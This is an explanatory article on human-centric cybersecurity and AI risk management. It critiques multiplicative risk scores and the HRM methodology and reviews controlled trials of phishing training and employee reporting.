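# Human-centric risk management for cybersecurity and AI

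## Risk assessment and the people in it

Human-centric risk management is an approach to cybersecurity and AI risk in which people are part of what an organisation assesses, contribute knowledge about what could go wrong, and decide what to do about it. Much of the work under that name comes from one group of European researchers and from two EU-funded projects, THEMIS 5.0 and FAITH. The group's paper *Challenges and efforts in managing AI trustworthiness risks* (2024) argues that AI risk frameworks neglect human factors and lack metrics for social threats. Whether this criticism is fair depends on how an ordinary risk assessment already deals with people.

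### How an assessment runs

A hospital's security team, for example, starts by listing its assets, which are the things of value being assessed, such as the patient-record database, the public website and the AI software that marks suspicious areas on chest X-rays. For each asset, the team names the threats (a criminal steals a password, a server fails) and the vulnerabilities that would let them do damage (staff share logins, there is no spare server). It rates the severity of each vulnerability and the impact, meaning how much harm would follow. Then it combines the ratings into a score and sorts the list by score.

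Someone must then choose a treatment for the risks near the top of the list. The usual options are to reduce the risk, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. For the shared logins, that could mean issuing faster login cards, buying insurance, taking the database off the network, or leaving things as they are. Researchers use the term "social controls" for measures aimed at people, such as training sessions, and distinguish them from technical controls such as encryption. After some months the team repeats the whole process, because staff, software and attackers all change.

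Several official documents standardise this procedure. ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2018), covers risk of any kind. ISO describes it as principles, a framework and a process, and does not certify anyone against it. ISO wants organisations to consider human behaviour and cultural factors as part of their context. ISO/IEC 27005 (ISO, 2022) adapts the general principles to information security and covers risk assessment, treatment, communication, monitoring and review.

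The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) is a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It divides the work into four functions: govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (establish what the system is for and whom it affects), measure, and manage. NIST is now revising it. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The 2023 text recommends that a diverse team inform decisions about risk, so part of its guidance on people may change.

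### What the scores mean

A common way to combine the ratings is to multiply them:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Impact

Threat here means how likely the attack or accident is. Instead of this formula, some methods use only likelihood and consequence, and HRM, a 2025 method, adds ratings of staff and attackers.

Suppose the hospital rates threat, vulnerability and impact as Low, Medium or High, scores these as 1, 2 and 3, and multiplies the scores. Vandals might deface the public website, which the team rates High for threat, High for vulnerability and Low for impact, so the risk scores 3 × 3 × 1 = 9. A faulty update might corrupt part of the X-ray archive, which the team rates Medium on all three factors, so that risk scores 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The hospital therefore ranks the website risk first.

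Low, Medium and High form an ordinal scale, which means the steps have an order but no fixed distance between them. So the 9 and the 8 rank the two risks without measuring them. They do not show that the website risk is an eighth larger, and a score of 18 would not mean twice the risk of a 9.

Even the ranking depends on the numbers chosen for the ratings. The hospital could also have written Low, Medium and High as 1, 4 and 5, which keeps them in the same order. The website would then score 25 and the archive 64, putting the archive ahead. Two risks are sure to keep their ranking under every such choice only if one is rated at least as high as the other on every factor.

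Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, points out that multiplication has no defined meaning on an ordinal scale and needs a ratio scale, like weight or probability. Nobody would try to multiply the words "high" and "moderate", but replacing them with numbers makes the calculation look valid. The labels can also be vague. Stølen (2021), in *Scales*, a University of Oslo lecture, asks what time interval a likelihood scale from "rare" to "guaranteed" refers to.

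The damage is easiest to see where ratings can be checked against real quantities. Krisper borrows an example of two fuel leaks, rated with the matrix in a US military safety standard. One leak spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably count as "frequent", but the matrix rates the first as a medium risk because each spill is negligible in severity, and the second as high. Yet the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second, so the matrix ranks them in the wrong order.

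Multiplying is also a problem because the factors are often not independent. Attackers look for weak targets, so the threat may grow with the vulnerability. Krisper warns that when factors move in opposite directions, the ranking can be worse than a random one. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, examined methods that use this formula to protect US infrastructure against terrorist attacks, and identified limitations that can stop them from directing resources to where they would reduce risk most.

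Krisper proposes replacing ranks with a range of real values for each factor, simulating many outcomes by computer, and comparing the losses with what the organisation is willing to bear. Draft US guidance moves in the same direction. NIST's bulletin *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (October 2026) describes the aim of stating technology risks in financial, mission and reputational terms, so that executives can weigh them against other risks.

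Much of what human-centric methods try to add to a risk assessment is harder to measure. An organization can count how often staff open a malicious attachment, but an attacker's motivation or a team's readiness has no natural unit, so somebody has to judge it on a scale. These scores are good enough for deciding what to discuss first, but a difference of a point or two is a poor reason to spend money on one risk and leave the other.

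### Scoring people, asking them, letting them decide

A risk assessment can score people thoroughly without anyone asking them anything. At the hospital, the security team sends staff fake phishing emails (messages that trick the reader into giving up a password), counts how many people click, and enters the result as a vulnerability rating. This includes the nurses in the assessment only as something to score. They are not treated as a source of knowledge, because nobody has asked them why the whole ward shares one login. They might have answered that signing in separately takes too long at the bedside. They are not decision-makers either, because they have no say in whether the money goes to a training course or to faster login cards.

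Security companies sell "human risk management" products that mostly just score employees' security behaviour and direct training at those who do badly. Despite the similar name, this is a much narrower subject than human-centric risk management.

The existing AI framework, NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), includes people in all three places, though they are different people. Organisations are to assess whether operators are proficient, collect feedback from outside the team that built the system, and make executive leadership responsible for the decisions. The European group's charge of neglect is therefore overstated. Its charge about metrics is better supported, since the Core lists operator proficiency as something to assess but provides no scale for it.

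The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) raised a different objection to the 2022 draft, arguing that communities affected by AI must have more than a "consultative" role. In the final version, organisations still consult them "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so the organisation whose system creates the risk also decides how much to consult the people who bear it.

It helps to have separate terms for these people, which the X-ray software can illustrate. The radiologist who reads a scan marked by the software is a user. The technician who keeps the software running, watches for faults and can switch it off is the operator. The head of radiology, who answers for the software when the hospital assesses it, is the asset owner. The patient is an affected person, because the output bears on the diagnosis even if the patient never learns that the software exists. NIST's *Appendix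 A* makes the same distinction between end users, who interact with a system, and affected individuals, who may not. In a small clinic, one doctor may well be the user, operator and asset owner.

### Feedback loops and human oversight

In a feedback loop, people report a problem, someone changes something, and someone reassesses the risk. The last step is easy to leave out. The State of Oregon's *User Feedback* (2026), an attachment to the state's AI use policy, is unusually concrete about the first two. Users give a thumbs up or down, say whether a bad answer was wrong, incomplete, unsafe or unclear, and can attach a screenshot. The product owner or a delegate reviews the reports regularly and sorts them by severity. Before continuing to use the system, the owner should be able to promise that a human will see each complaint and that repeated problems will lead to changes in the system.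 The procedure does not include reassessing the risk. NIST's Core comes closer because it calls for reports and appeals from users and affected communities to be incorporated into the metrics for evaluating the system.

A fix can reduce one risk and create another. Say the radiologists report that the software misses small tumours on images from the portable X-ray machine, so the hospital sends all those images to human readers. The misses stop, but the queue gets longer and some patients wait days for an urgent result. Unless someone reopens the assessment, the old risk keeps its old score and the new risk goes unrecorded.

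Human oversight is people's ability to understand, monitor, correct and stop an AI system. NIST asks organisations to document how they oversee their systems and to assign responsibility for overriding or deactivating a system that does not work as intended. Some of this is a legal duty in the EU. Feedback does not guarantee oversight, because a patient who reports a wrong result may have no power over the software, and a technician who can turn it off may not know that the results are wrong.

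The related term "human-centred AI" refers to a way of designing systems. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, insists that people must keep ultimate authority over such systems even when the AI works alongside them as a collaborator. People can have this authority on paper without being able to exercise it, but their ability to do so can be tested.

### Risk work outside the written frameworks

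All these documents describe what organisations should do. It is harder to find out what practitioners actually do, partly because few of them want to discuss it on the record. *AI and the Iterable Epistopics of Risk* (Crabtree, McGarry and Urquhart, 2024) draws on about five hours of conversation, without set questions, with five who would: three staff of a medical-device company, a cybersecurity expert who works on machine learning in vehicles, and a policy expert who had worked for the UK regulator of medical devices. ("Epistopics" is a sociologist's word for topics of knowledge as people handle them in their daily work.) The medical-device company required a non-disclosure agreement and approved what the researchers could report.

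The security expert described a car's braking system with between 18 and 23 sensors, all augmented by machine learning. The safety engineers who had to sign off on the system said, "There is no machine learning on my vehicle." An assessment that begins with a list of assets would be wrong from the start, because their list would leave out the machine learning. The same expert pointed out that someone could set off the car's emergency brakes by shining bright lights at the sensors, without breaking into its computers.

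The device company's director of research described disease screening in England, where the lowest-paid reader looks at an image first and passes doubtful ones up a chain of more expensive people. Automation was added at two different points in this chain. The sensitivity (the share of ill people the process catches) and the specificity (the share of healthy people it clears) differed between the two, because the system as a whole behaved differently. Rating the software on its own would not have shown this difference.

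Customers also change the risk. The company built a version that could answer "I don't know" and pass the image to a person, which it did for about one image in ten. Some customers did not want the extra work. More automation was possible but would cause more errors, and someone had to decide, without a formula, how many were tolerable.

Outside checks may not catch such things. The director said that the private bodies that certify devices could in principle ask to see the source code, but they lack the expertise and instead check whether the company's development process is in order. The security expert was asked, in effect, how an engineer could justify signing off a system whose interactions nobody can measure, and admitted to not knowing.

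Crabtree and colleagues overstate their case when they write that, to the best of their knowledge, none of the risks they found appear in the general frameworks. NIST acknowledges in the summary of its framework that AI risk can come from who operates a system and the social setting of its use, and warns in the framework's Core that those in charge of one part of the process often cannot see the others. But a general framework cannot contain the details of a particular setting, such as that a certain braking system has learned components, or that moving the software one step along a certain chain of readers changes the error rate. Somebody who works there has to supply those details.

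Five people cannot show how often that fails to happen, especially when all of them were partners in the same research project. Crabtree and colleagues reply that qualitative work should be judged on insight, not numbers. That seems right for the claim that such risks exist, but their work gives no estimate of what share of risk work goes on outside the documents.

Three questions apply to any method, trial or law meant to bring people into risk management. The first is who is scored, who is consulted and who decides. The second is whether anything changes when people report something, and whether anyone reassesses the risk. The third is whether anyone is better able to oversee an AI system afterwards.

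## Human-Centric Risk Management in a small health-care firm

Human-Centric Risk Management (HRM) is a method for small and medium-sized firms that want to include their staff and their likely attackers in a cybersecurity assessment. Kioskli, Seralidou and Polemi (2025), in *A Practical Human-Centric Risk Management (HRM) Methodology*, base it on ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, and demonstrate it on a small health-care firm with two sites. They start from the usual product of threat, vulnerability and impact and add two terms for people:

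Risk = T × V × I × AP × 1/UP

AP is the adversary profile, a score for how capable and motivated a likely attacker is. UP is the user profile, a score for how securely the people who use the asset behave. A stronger attacker raises the risk, and careful users lower it because the formula divides by their score. Several people usually share an asset, so the method uses the lowest UP among them, which makes sense because an attacker may need only one person to give away a password.

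### Three phases and the workshops

In phase A, which Kioskli and colleagues call cartography, the firm records each asset with its technical details, location and owner, and draws a diagram of how data moves between assets. It also lists everyone who owns or uses the assets, including their access rights and supervisors, and then scores the users and the likely attackers. Phase B is an ordinary risk assessment with the user and attacker profiles added, and it ends with a list of possible measures. The firm can use free tools for the technical ratings. In phase C, it chooses among the measures and writes a plan.

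The firm holds co-creation workshops throughout this process. In these facilitated meetings, users and other stakeholders help identify risks and choose measures. Participants include security managers, system administrators, ordinary employees, suppliers, auditors and outside penetration testers, who are hired to attack a system and find its weaknesses. In phase A, the firm measures the user profiles at the workshops. In phase B, participants brainstorm and try out ideas for measures that their colleagues would adopt.

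Staff help propose measures, but in the phase C workshops the firm's management weighs each measure's costs and benefits and decides whether to carry it out at once, postpone it or ignore it. Kioskli and colleagues expect people to accept security rules more readily if they helped write them. They cite general work on co-creation to support this, but report no results from workshops of their own.

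### How people become scores

The example profile of a secure user has seven traits. Four concern personality: vigilance, responsibility combined with curiosity, openness to new experiences, and resilience. The other three are social, including a talent for "forging strong bonds with each co-worker". Kioskli and colleagues write that the profile also covers technical skills, motivation and triggers for secure behaviour, but the profile's table has no rows for these. Staff answer anonymised questionnaires, though the paper does not include one.

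The firm cannot survey its attackers, so it has to infer the adversary profile from past attacks and threat intelligence (shared information about who is attacking whom, and how). The attacker's traits include extraversion, conscientiousness, openness, discomfort with social norms, a lack of conventional relationships, a dislike of small talk, and skill at manipulating people. For instance, someone who leads discussions on a hacking forum would rate highly on extraversion, and someone who keeps trying new techniques would rate highly on openness.

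The method converts both profiles into scores with the same scale:

| Level | Strength of traits | Score | Suggested social measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 96–100% | 10 | Threat-intelligence updates, ethical training, advanced exercises |
| High | 80–95% | 8 | Threat-intelligence updates, ethical training, exercises |
| Medium | 21–79% | 5 | Behaviour interventions, operational training, exercises |
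| Basic | 5–20% | 2 | Awareness, behaviour interventions, operational training |
| Low | Below 5% | 0 | Awareness, behaviour interventions, basic training and exercises |

The medium band is so wide that an employee at 22% gets the same score of 5 as one at 79%, while one more percentage point would raise the second employee's score to 8. Krisper lists both effects among the standard faults of such scales, which hide large differences within a band and exaggerate small ones at its edge.

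It is also unclear how a firm should calculate the percentages. In reply to a reviewer, Kioskli and colleagues explained that assessors rate each of an attacker's traits from 1 to 5 and then aggregate the ratings, but not whether they should add them, average them or combine them some other way. The scale also requires a minimum strength on each trait. Taken literally, this would give a highly capable attacker a low score for lacking a single trait, such as a dislike of small talk.

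To choose measures, HRM draws on a model that the behaviour researcher B. J. Fogg published in 2009. In this model, B = MAT, a behaviour (B) depends on motivation (M), ability (A) and a trigger (T) that prompts it. Because the three factors are multiplied, the behaviour will not happen if one is missing altogether. Suppose a nurse leaves a shared computer unlocked. If the nurse sees no harm in it, the problem is motivation, and an explanation might help. If logging back in takes too long, the problem is ability, and faster login cards would help. If the nurse forgets, a reminder on the screen would be a trigger.

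This is a useful way to think about the problem, but the scores don't reflect it. The suggested measures depend only on a person's level, so all three versions of this nurse would get the same awareness session and training if they scored 2. The difference might still come up in a workshop.

### The clinic

The firm in the example has two sites, each with a server and networked computers, and they share an encrypted database of patient data. The example starts when a doctor logs in and notices that a lot of sensitive patient data is missing. Kioskli and colleagues then go through the phases. They list the buildings, network equipment, software, data and people. The users are two doctors, two patients, a nurse, an administrator, a technician and one other staff member.

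Because patients count as users, the lowest user score may well be a patient's if patients have accounts that reach the database. The firm's risk would then depend on that patient's vigilance and resilience, even though the workshops do not include patients.

The list of threats has seven entries, including hardware failure, user errors and abuse of access privileges. One example of such abuse is somebody using a doctor's account to delete patient data, which would explain what the doctor saw. The assessment instead rates unauthorised access by anonymous internet users, which may be the wrong threat. The clinic uses a rating method from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free guidance on software security, and OWASP notes that an insider may be a much more likely attacker than an anonymous outsider.

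OWASP's method rates likelihood by averaging eight factors, each scored from 0 to 9. Four describe the attackers, and the clinic scores their skill at 6, motive at 9, opportunity at 4 and group size at 9. The other four describe the vulnerability, including how easy it is to find and exploit, and score 7, 9, 6 and 3. All eight average about 6.6, which counts as high. The business impact scores are 3 for financial damage, 5 for reputation, and 7 each for non-compliance and privacy. They average 5.5, which counts as medium. OWASP's table rates the overall severity as High when likelihood is high and impact is medium, and Kioskli and colleagues report the same result.

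The risk was already high before user profiles were considered. The firm responds with better access control, encryption, policies, audits, alarms and locked storage. It also provides staff with phishing simulations, data-protection seminars, and IT training tailored to their traits.

These controls are sensible and would suit almost any clinic. Kioskli, Seralidou and Polemi (2024) proposed the same ones in their December 2024 preprint, which has the same title, without working through the HRM formula for the clinic. They added that step after a reviewer asked for it, and the controls did not change.

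### Working out the missing product

In the added step, the attacker scores 7 for skill, 8 for motive, 6 for opportunity and 7 for size, and the doctors' UP is "assumed to be 8". Kioskli and colleagues then conclude that the risk is high, but they give no numbers for T, V and I, no product, and no threshold above which a product counts as high.

We can still calculate the human part of the formula. The four attacker ratings average 7, so AP/UP is 7/8, or 0.875. Multiplying by this reduces the risk by an eighth, so the clinic looks safer than it did under the ordinary formula, even though the assessment now includes a skilled, motivated attacker. This happens whenever the attacker's score is lower than the user's.

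A factor below 1 does no harm if a firm scores all its risks with HRM and the factor applies to all of them equally, because only their relative sizes matter. But the clinic example has only one calculated risk, so calling it high means comparing it with some outside standard, and the absolute size of the number matters for that comparison.

The user score of 8 also breaks the method's rule, which is to use the lowest score among everyone who interacts with the database. The firm's user inventory puts the first doctor at the Basic level, which converts to 2, so the human factor should be 7/2, or 3.5, four times as large as before. It could be even larger, because the paper gives no scores for the nurse, the patients or anyone else.

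If one of them falls below 5% and scores 0, the formula divides by zero and the risk is undefined. The formula therefore fails for the least careful employees, the people it was supposed to flag. Using the level numbers from 1 to 5 would avoid this, but the example's score of 8 shows that Kioskli and colleagues intend the 0-to-10 scale.

An attacker score of 0 causes the opposite problem. Krisper warns that a zero in a multiplied scale cancels every other factor. Under HRM, a weak attacker scored at 0 would therefore reduce the risk to zero even if the vulnerability and impact were severe. Four of the clinic's seven threats have no attacker because they are purely accidental, such as a technician bringing down a server by mistake. An AP of 0 would erase these threats from the assessment, and HRM has no other value for them.

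### Counting the attacker twice

The ordinary formula already accounts for the attacker, since T covers how likely an attack is. In the clinic example, half of the OWASP likelihood factors describe the attackers. Multiplying by AP therefore counts the attackers twice. The example also does not use the personality profile that HRM proposes. It calculates AP from OWASP's four attacker factors, with slightly different ratings from the ones the clinic gave earlier but the same average of 7. HRM's scale has no score of 7, since it skips from 5 to 8.

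The vulnerability rating counts attackers a third time. Kioskli and colleagues write that the clinic should use the AP score to rate how easily attackers could find and exploit the weakness. They partly recognise the overlap, since they describe the OWASP result as including the attacker to some extent and at one point multiply it only by 1/UP. That version is better, but a few lines later they return to the full formula, which includes AP.

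Krisper's point about correlated factors applies here. If two scales always move together, the second adds weight but no information. A firm that counts attackers three times will therefore rank risks with capable attackers above risks with ordinary causes, such as a failing hard drive.

People disagreed about how much weight to give attacker skill even before HRM. OWASP opens its method with a disclaimer about years of debate on this question, refers readers to "more mature, popular, or well established" alternatives, and refuses further edits on the subject.

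### Anonymous profiles with names attached

The user inventory has a column for each person that lists their full name, role, location, contact details, supervisor, UP score and training needs, although Kioskli and colleagues call the user profiles anonymous. Anyone who can open the file can see who scored 2. Even without names, the roles would identify people at a site with one nurse and one technician.

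The lowest-score rule makes this worse. Only the weakest user's score enters the formula, so training everybody else does not change the calculated risk, and a manager who wants to lower it has to identify that user. Staff who realise this have a reason to give flattering answers. A firm could protect them by having an outsider collect the questionnaires and pass on only the lowest score for each asset, but then it would not know whom to train. Even without the law on profiling employees, a firm would have to choose between honest answers and individual training plans, although the method is meant to provide both.

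### Does personality predict secure behaviour?

Most of the evidence concerns the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, which only partly match HRM's traits. Some of this evidence supports profiling. *Personality as a predictor of cyber security behavior* used questionnaires from 676 undergraduates and found significant correlations between personality and the security habits they reported. However, students who describe themselves as careful may also be inclined to say they are careful with passwords, whether or not they are.

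Personality traits are only weakly linked to security behaviour. Okwata and Razzaque (2026), in *Routing Cybersecurity Awareness Training by FFM Personality Trait*, put the typical correlation at 0.1 to 0.3, which means that a trait accounts for about 1% to 9% of the variation in behaviour between people. Muhanad, Abuelezz and colleagues (2025), in *Personality traits as predictors of vulnerability to persuasion in social engineering*, showed 12 scenarios to 651 people in the Gulf states and the UK. Half of the scenarios contained a persuasion technique that fraudsters use, such as an appeal to authority, and half had it neutralised. Personality only weakly predicted who would trust the stranger in the scenario and comply, and the researchers doubt that it should play much part in customised security measures.

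Studies disagree on whether particular personality traits make people more or less susceptible to phishing. *It's the deceiver and the receiver* describes one earlier study in which agreeable, open and extraverted people were more susceptible, and another in which only conscientious people were. A third study, with 50 emails and 58 people who knew what the task was, found correlations ranging from -0.11 to 0.18, most of them not statistically significant. In *Profiling User Vulnerability to Phishing Through Psychological and Behavioral Factors* (2026), openness, extraversion and agreeableness were associated with better recognition of phishing. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* reports similarly conflicting findings on neuroticism. In one study, anxious people responded more to emails about prizes, while in another they were so suspicious that they mistook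 harmless emails for phishing.

This complicates HRM, which treats openness and strong bonds with colleagues as signs of a secure user. That may hold for some attacks, but a sociable employee could be an easier target for a caller who pretends to be a colleague in trouble.

Measuring one person's traits is also difficult. Okwata and Razzaque used a ten-question personality test with two questions per trait. When people took this test twice, their two scores correlated at only 0.49 for neuroticism in a German sample and 0.79 for extraversion in an American one. The test's developers warned against using it for decisions about individuals. Longer tests are more reliable but take more staff time.

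Okwata and Razzaque still tested whether matching training to personality would help. They gave one group of 40 adults a standard awareness video. In a second group of 34, most received a module chosen by their dominant trait: flashcards for openness, a podcast with pretend loyalty points for extraversion, or stories for agreeableness. The rest received a general video. The second group scored 35.9 out of 40 on a test afterwards, compared with 30.8 for the first.

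The results look encouraging, but participants were not randomly assigned (the first people to get in touch went into the video group), the test had only four questions, and there was no follow-up. No group received a module mismatched to its personality, so flashcards and podcasts may work better than a video regardless of personality. Okwata and Razzaque themselves suggest that tailoring training to departments may be more defensible than tailoring it to individuals.

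The most useful predictors of risky behaviour may be employees' circumstances and attitudes at work rather than their traits. *Falling for phishing attempts* (2023), which used a simulated phishing attack in realistic conditions, found that short employment and low satisfaction and loyalty were the best predictors, while skill at spotting phishing emails was only a modest one. The seven HRM traits do not cover length of employment or satisfaction with the firm. Kioskli and colleagues mention stress, excessive workloads and unclear roles as sources of risk but leave them out of the profile, even though an employer can change a workload far more easily than an employee's openness to experience.

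On this evidence, a firm could reasonably use profiles to decide that new staff need more help or that one department needs a different kind of training. The data are far too weak to justify dividing a risk score by a measure of one person's personality.

### Can the score still set priorities?

Multiplying ordinal ratings has no defined meaning, as Krisper and others have argued, and HRM multiplies more of them than the ordinary formula does. It also divides, which treats a user rated 10 as exactly five times as safe as one rated 2, though nobody has measured any such ratio. Under the formula, training that raises the weakest user from 2 to 5 removes 60% of the risk, but that figure comes entirely from the numbers someone chose for the levels.

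Defenders of such scores usually argue that they only set priorities. OWASP makes this argument for its own method, acknowledging that the estimates are quite uncertain and describing the factors as an aid to reaching a sensible result. A rating system also saves a team from arguing about what to fix first. That is of some use to a small clinic with no security department, where a rough list is better than none.

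But HRM can also rank assets in the wrong order. Suppose the clinic rates threat, vulnerability and impact from 1 to 3 and compares two assets that face the same attacker, with an AP of 7. The appointment calendar rates 2 × 2 × 1 = 4, and its least careful user is the Basic doctor. The backup server rates 3 × 3 × 2 = 18, and its only user is an administrator at the Very high level. With HRM's scores of 2 and 10 for these users, the calendar comes to 14 and the server to 12.6. HRM therefore puts the calendar first, although the server rates higher for threat, vulnerability and impact.

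Careless users might justify ranking the calendar above the server, but the order reverses if the clinic replaces the two users' scores with their level numbers, 2 and 5. The calendar then stays at 14 and the server rises to 25.2, although the users, the assets and the attacker have not changed.

The clinic could use the same information more safely by leaving out the multiplication. It could keep its OWASP rating and write beside it that one doctor with access to the database needs help with passwords, so that readers can decide how much that matters.

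### What the reviewers asked, and what nobody tested

In the reviews published with the paper, one reviewer asked why the attacker's skill was rated 6, what the number meant and who assigned it. Kioskli and colleagues responded by naming someone to provide each rating. Their list has more than a dozen job titles, including security analysts, network engineers, compliance officers, financial analysts and public relations specialists, but the clinic's user list has only one administrator and one technician. None of the raters is a doctor or nurse, so the people who know how the ward uses its computers answer questionnaires and suggest measures but do not rate the threat.

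The same answer wrongly defines "size" as the potential impact of the attack. OWASP uses it to mean the size of the group of attackers. A firm that followed the paper would count impact twice, once in the likelihood score and again when it multiplied that score by impact.

The reviewer also asked for the value of the HRM score and where it fell on the scale. Kioskli and colleagues replied that "additional information has been included", and the reviewer accepted the revised paper. The other reviewer noted that many of the references were to the group's own work. This matters most for the claim that attacker profiles improve risk estimates, because Kioskli is an author of all three studies cited for it. The same reviewer also asked how other researchers regarded the technical tools that HRM relies on, but Kioskli and colleagues declined, saying that their paper was a practical guide. All three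 authors work for trustilio, a Dutch company, and the preprint lists funding from five EU projects, including THEMIS 5.0 and FAITH.

They acknowledged some limits when the reviewers asked them to. The profiles depend on the quality of the available data and psychological assessments, and small firms may lack the resources to use the method fully. The second limit is serious because the method is intended for small firms. They leave empirical studies and pilot projects to future work. The journal accepted the paper five weeks after they submitted it, which gave them time to add explanations but hardly enough to run a trial.

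It is unclear whether the clinic exists. Kioskli and colleagues write that the workshops took place and produced scores, but they show only one score and assume the one they use. They do not report checking whether two assessors would give the same employee the same score, whether people with low scores cause more incidents, or whether HRM's ranking leads to better decisions than OWASP's alone. They also do not report whether the workshops changed anyone's behaviour.

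The method collects feedback through questionnaire answers and workshop proposals. After treating the risks, the firm updates its inventories, and Kioskli and colleagues accept that it may need to repeat the assessment when things change. But they set no date for this and do not tell the firm to score people again after training, so a doctor could complete every course and still have a score of 2. HRM also covers only cybersecurity and has no step to help staff oversee an AI system. The group later addressed this gap with a method that scores whole teams.

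Staff have no way to report a problem between assessments. The doctor who found the patient data missing had the most important information in the example, but the paper does not mention anyone the doctor could tell.

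## Trials of phishing training and employee reporting

HRM prescribes awareness sessions and basic training for users with low scores. Other researchers have tested whether such training helps against phishing, which a company can measure by sending fake phishing emails and counting who clicks. Anyone who clicks usually lands on a web page that explains the mistake and how to spot such emails. This is called embedded training.

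Some phishing emails fool far more people than others, so a falling click rate does not show that training works. In one trial at a Californian hospital group, 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about a suspended Outlook account, while 31% clicked on one about vacation policy. If the group had sent everyone the vacation email first and the Outlook email later, its staff would have seemed to improve even if the training had no effect. A fair test needs a control group that gets the same emails but no training.

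### The San Diego trial

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed a controlled trial at the hospital group UC San Diego Health, which sent eight monthly rounds of fake phishing emails to 19,789 employees in 2023. The hospital group used ten different emails and divided its staff at random into five groups of about 3,950. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those in the other four groups saw either a static page of advice or an interactive exercise with questions. Each type of training had a general version and a version tailored to the email the employee had just fallen for.

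The trained groups clicked less often, but only by 1.7 percentage points on average (about 12%, compared with just under 14%). The difference is statistically significant but tiny compared with the differences between emails. Over the eight months, 56% of staff clicked at least once, and hundreds of people who had avoided the first seven emails fell for the eighth.

One likely reason is that most people barely read the training. They closed the page immediately in 37% to 51% of sessions, depending on the type of training. They stayed for less than a minute in over three quarters of sessions and finished the material in 24%. Ho said in the University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training* that this was not too surprising, because employees treat security as a secondary goal.

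The evidence is most favorable for interactive training. People who completed an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to fail a later test than people who were offered one but did not finish it. The exercise may have taught them something, or careful people may be more likely to finish exercises. Ho and colleagues lean towards the first explanation because people who completed the static page showed no such improvement. But finishing the interactive version required answering every question, so it may have selected for more careful people than the static page did.

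Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem and shows no advantage for interactive training. Averaged over the ten emails, the static and interactive groups both clicked about 12% of the time. This doesn't rule out a benefit for those who finish the training, because people completed only about a fifth of the interactive sessions, too few to change the group's average much.

The hospital's annual course did no better. Staff who had completed it within the last month clicked about as often as those who were overdue to repeat it. This part of the study had no untrained group because everyone has to take the course.

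### When training backfires

An earlier trial found that embedded training made employees more likely to fall for phishing. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes the 15-month trial at a company of more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT services. In total, 14,733 employees received eight fake phishing emails each. The company counted how often they clicked and how often they then did something dangerous, such as entering a password or enabling macros (small programs inside a document). Half the employees saw a training page after a dangerous action, and could close it without reading it. That half performed 2,730 dangerous actions, 27% more than the 2,155 in the untrained half.

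A specialist firm had designed the page, which followed published guidelines. A questionnaire suggests that the page may have reassured people. Of the respondents who remembered it, 43% said it made them feel safe and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. This evidence is weak because only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire. However, it was supported by interviews in a later trial, which found that some employees thought the page meant IT had stopped a real attack.

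*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, Jost and colleagues, 2024) describes the later trial, which tried to separate the effect of the training's content from the effect of being reminded about phishing. Its 4,554 participants received three fake phishing emails over six weeks. Some of those who fell for one saw a training page, while others received an email, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean compulsory training. The control group received no follow-up after a failure.

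Among people who failed at least one test, 7.9% of the control group failed all three, compared with 0.7% of those who saw the training page and 1.5% of those who got the warning. These are about ten, one and two people, too few to estimate the rates precisely. Still, the warning worked about as well as the training, even though it taught nothing about phishing. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from being reminded that phishing exists. Making the training mandatory for the most susceptible employees did not significantly help them.

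If the benefit comes from the reminder, a simple email to everyone might work as well as giving people at different levels different training, as HRM does.

### Replications and contrary results

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested compulsory training at a US financial technology firm. Of 12,511 employees, 6,023 watched lectures and took a quiz, 6,026 also did interactive exercises, and 462 had no training until afterwards. Each then received one fake phishing email. The click rates were 10.6% for the lecture group, 10.4% for the group that also did exercises and 9.8% for the untrained group.

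The paper's title slightly overstates the evidence. The control group had only 462 people, so the margin of error on the difference between it and the trained groups is nearly three percentage points either way, and the trial could easily have missed an improvement as small as the one in San Diego. The comparison between the two kinds of training is much more reliable, and there the exercises added almost nothing. There was also weak evidence that training helped people with the hardest emails but made them click more on easy ones.

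Training has shown larger benefits in studies that measure knowledge. Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024) combined 69 studies of cybersecurity training and found that it improved knowledge and attitudes by about one standard deviation, which is a large effect. The estimated effect on behaviour was 0.36 standard deviations (95% confidence interval -0.09 to 0.80), so the true effect could be zero. Their literature search ended in August 2023, before most of these trials were published.

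Some newer training products have been tested only with quizzes, which is a reason for caution. *Enhancing User Resilience Against AI-Augmented Phishing* (2026) reports a university pilot of customised training in which quiz scores averaged 93 with the new system, 85 with a commercial product and 82 with no training. The pilot did not measure what people did with their email at work.

The most encouraging workplace result comes from *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025), which followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 companies under one European owner through 2024. Anyone who fell for a fake email had to complete a short course before going back to work. The share of fake emails that succeeded dropped from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter.

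Compulsory training may well work better than a page that people can close. But the study had no untrained group for comparison, and the emails' success rates ranged from 0% to 36%, so the fall could partly reflect which emails went out when. Tóth and colleagues also write that people who failed and took the course were 70% less likely to fail again. In fact, about 70% of those who failed once did not fail again, which is hardly an improvement on the 64.5% of all employees who never failed.

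The data support focusing on new staff, who during hiring periods were less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the successful attacks.

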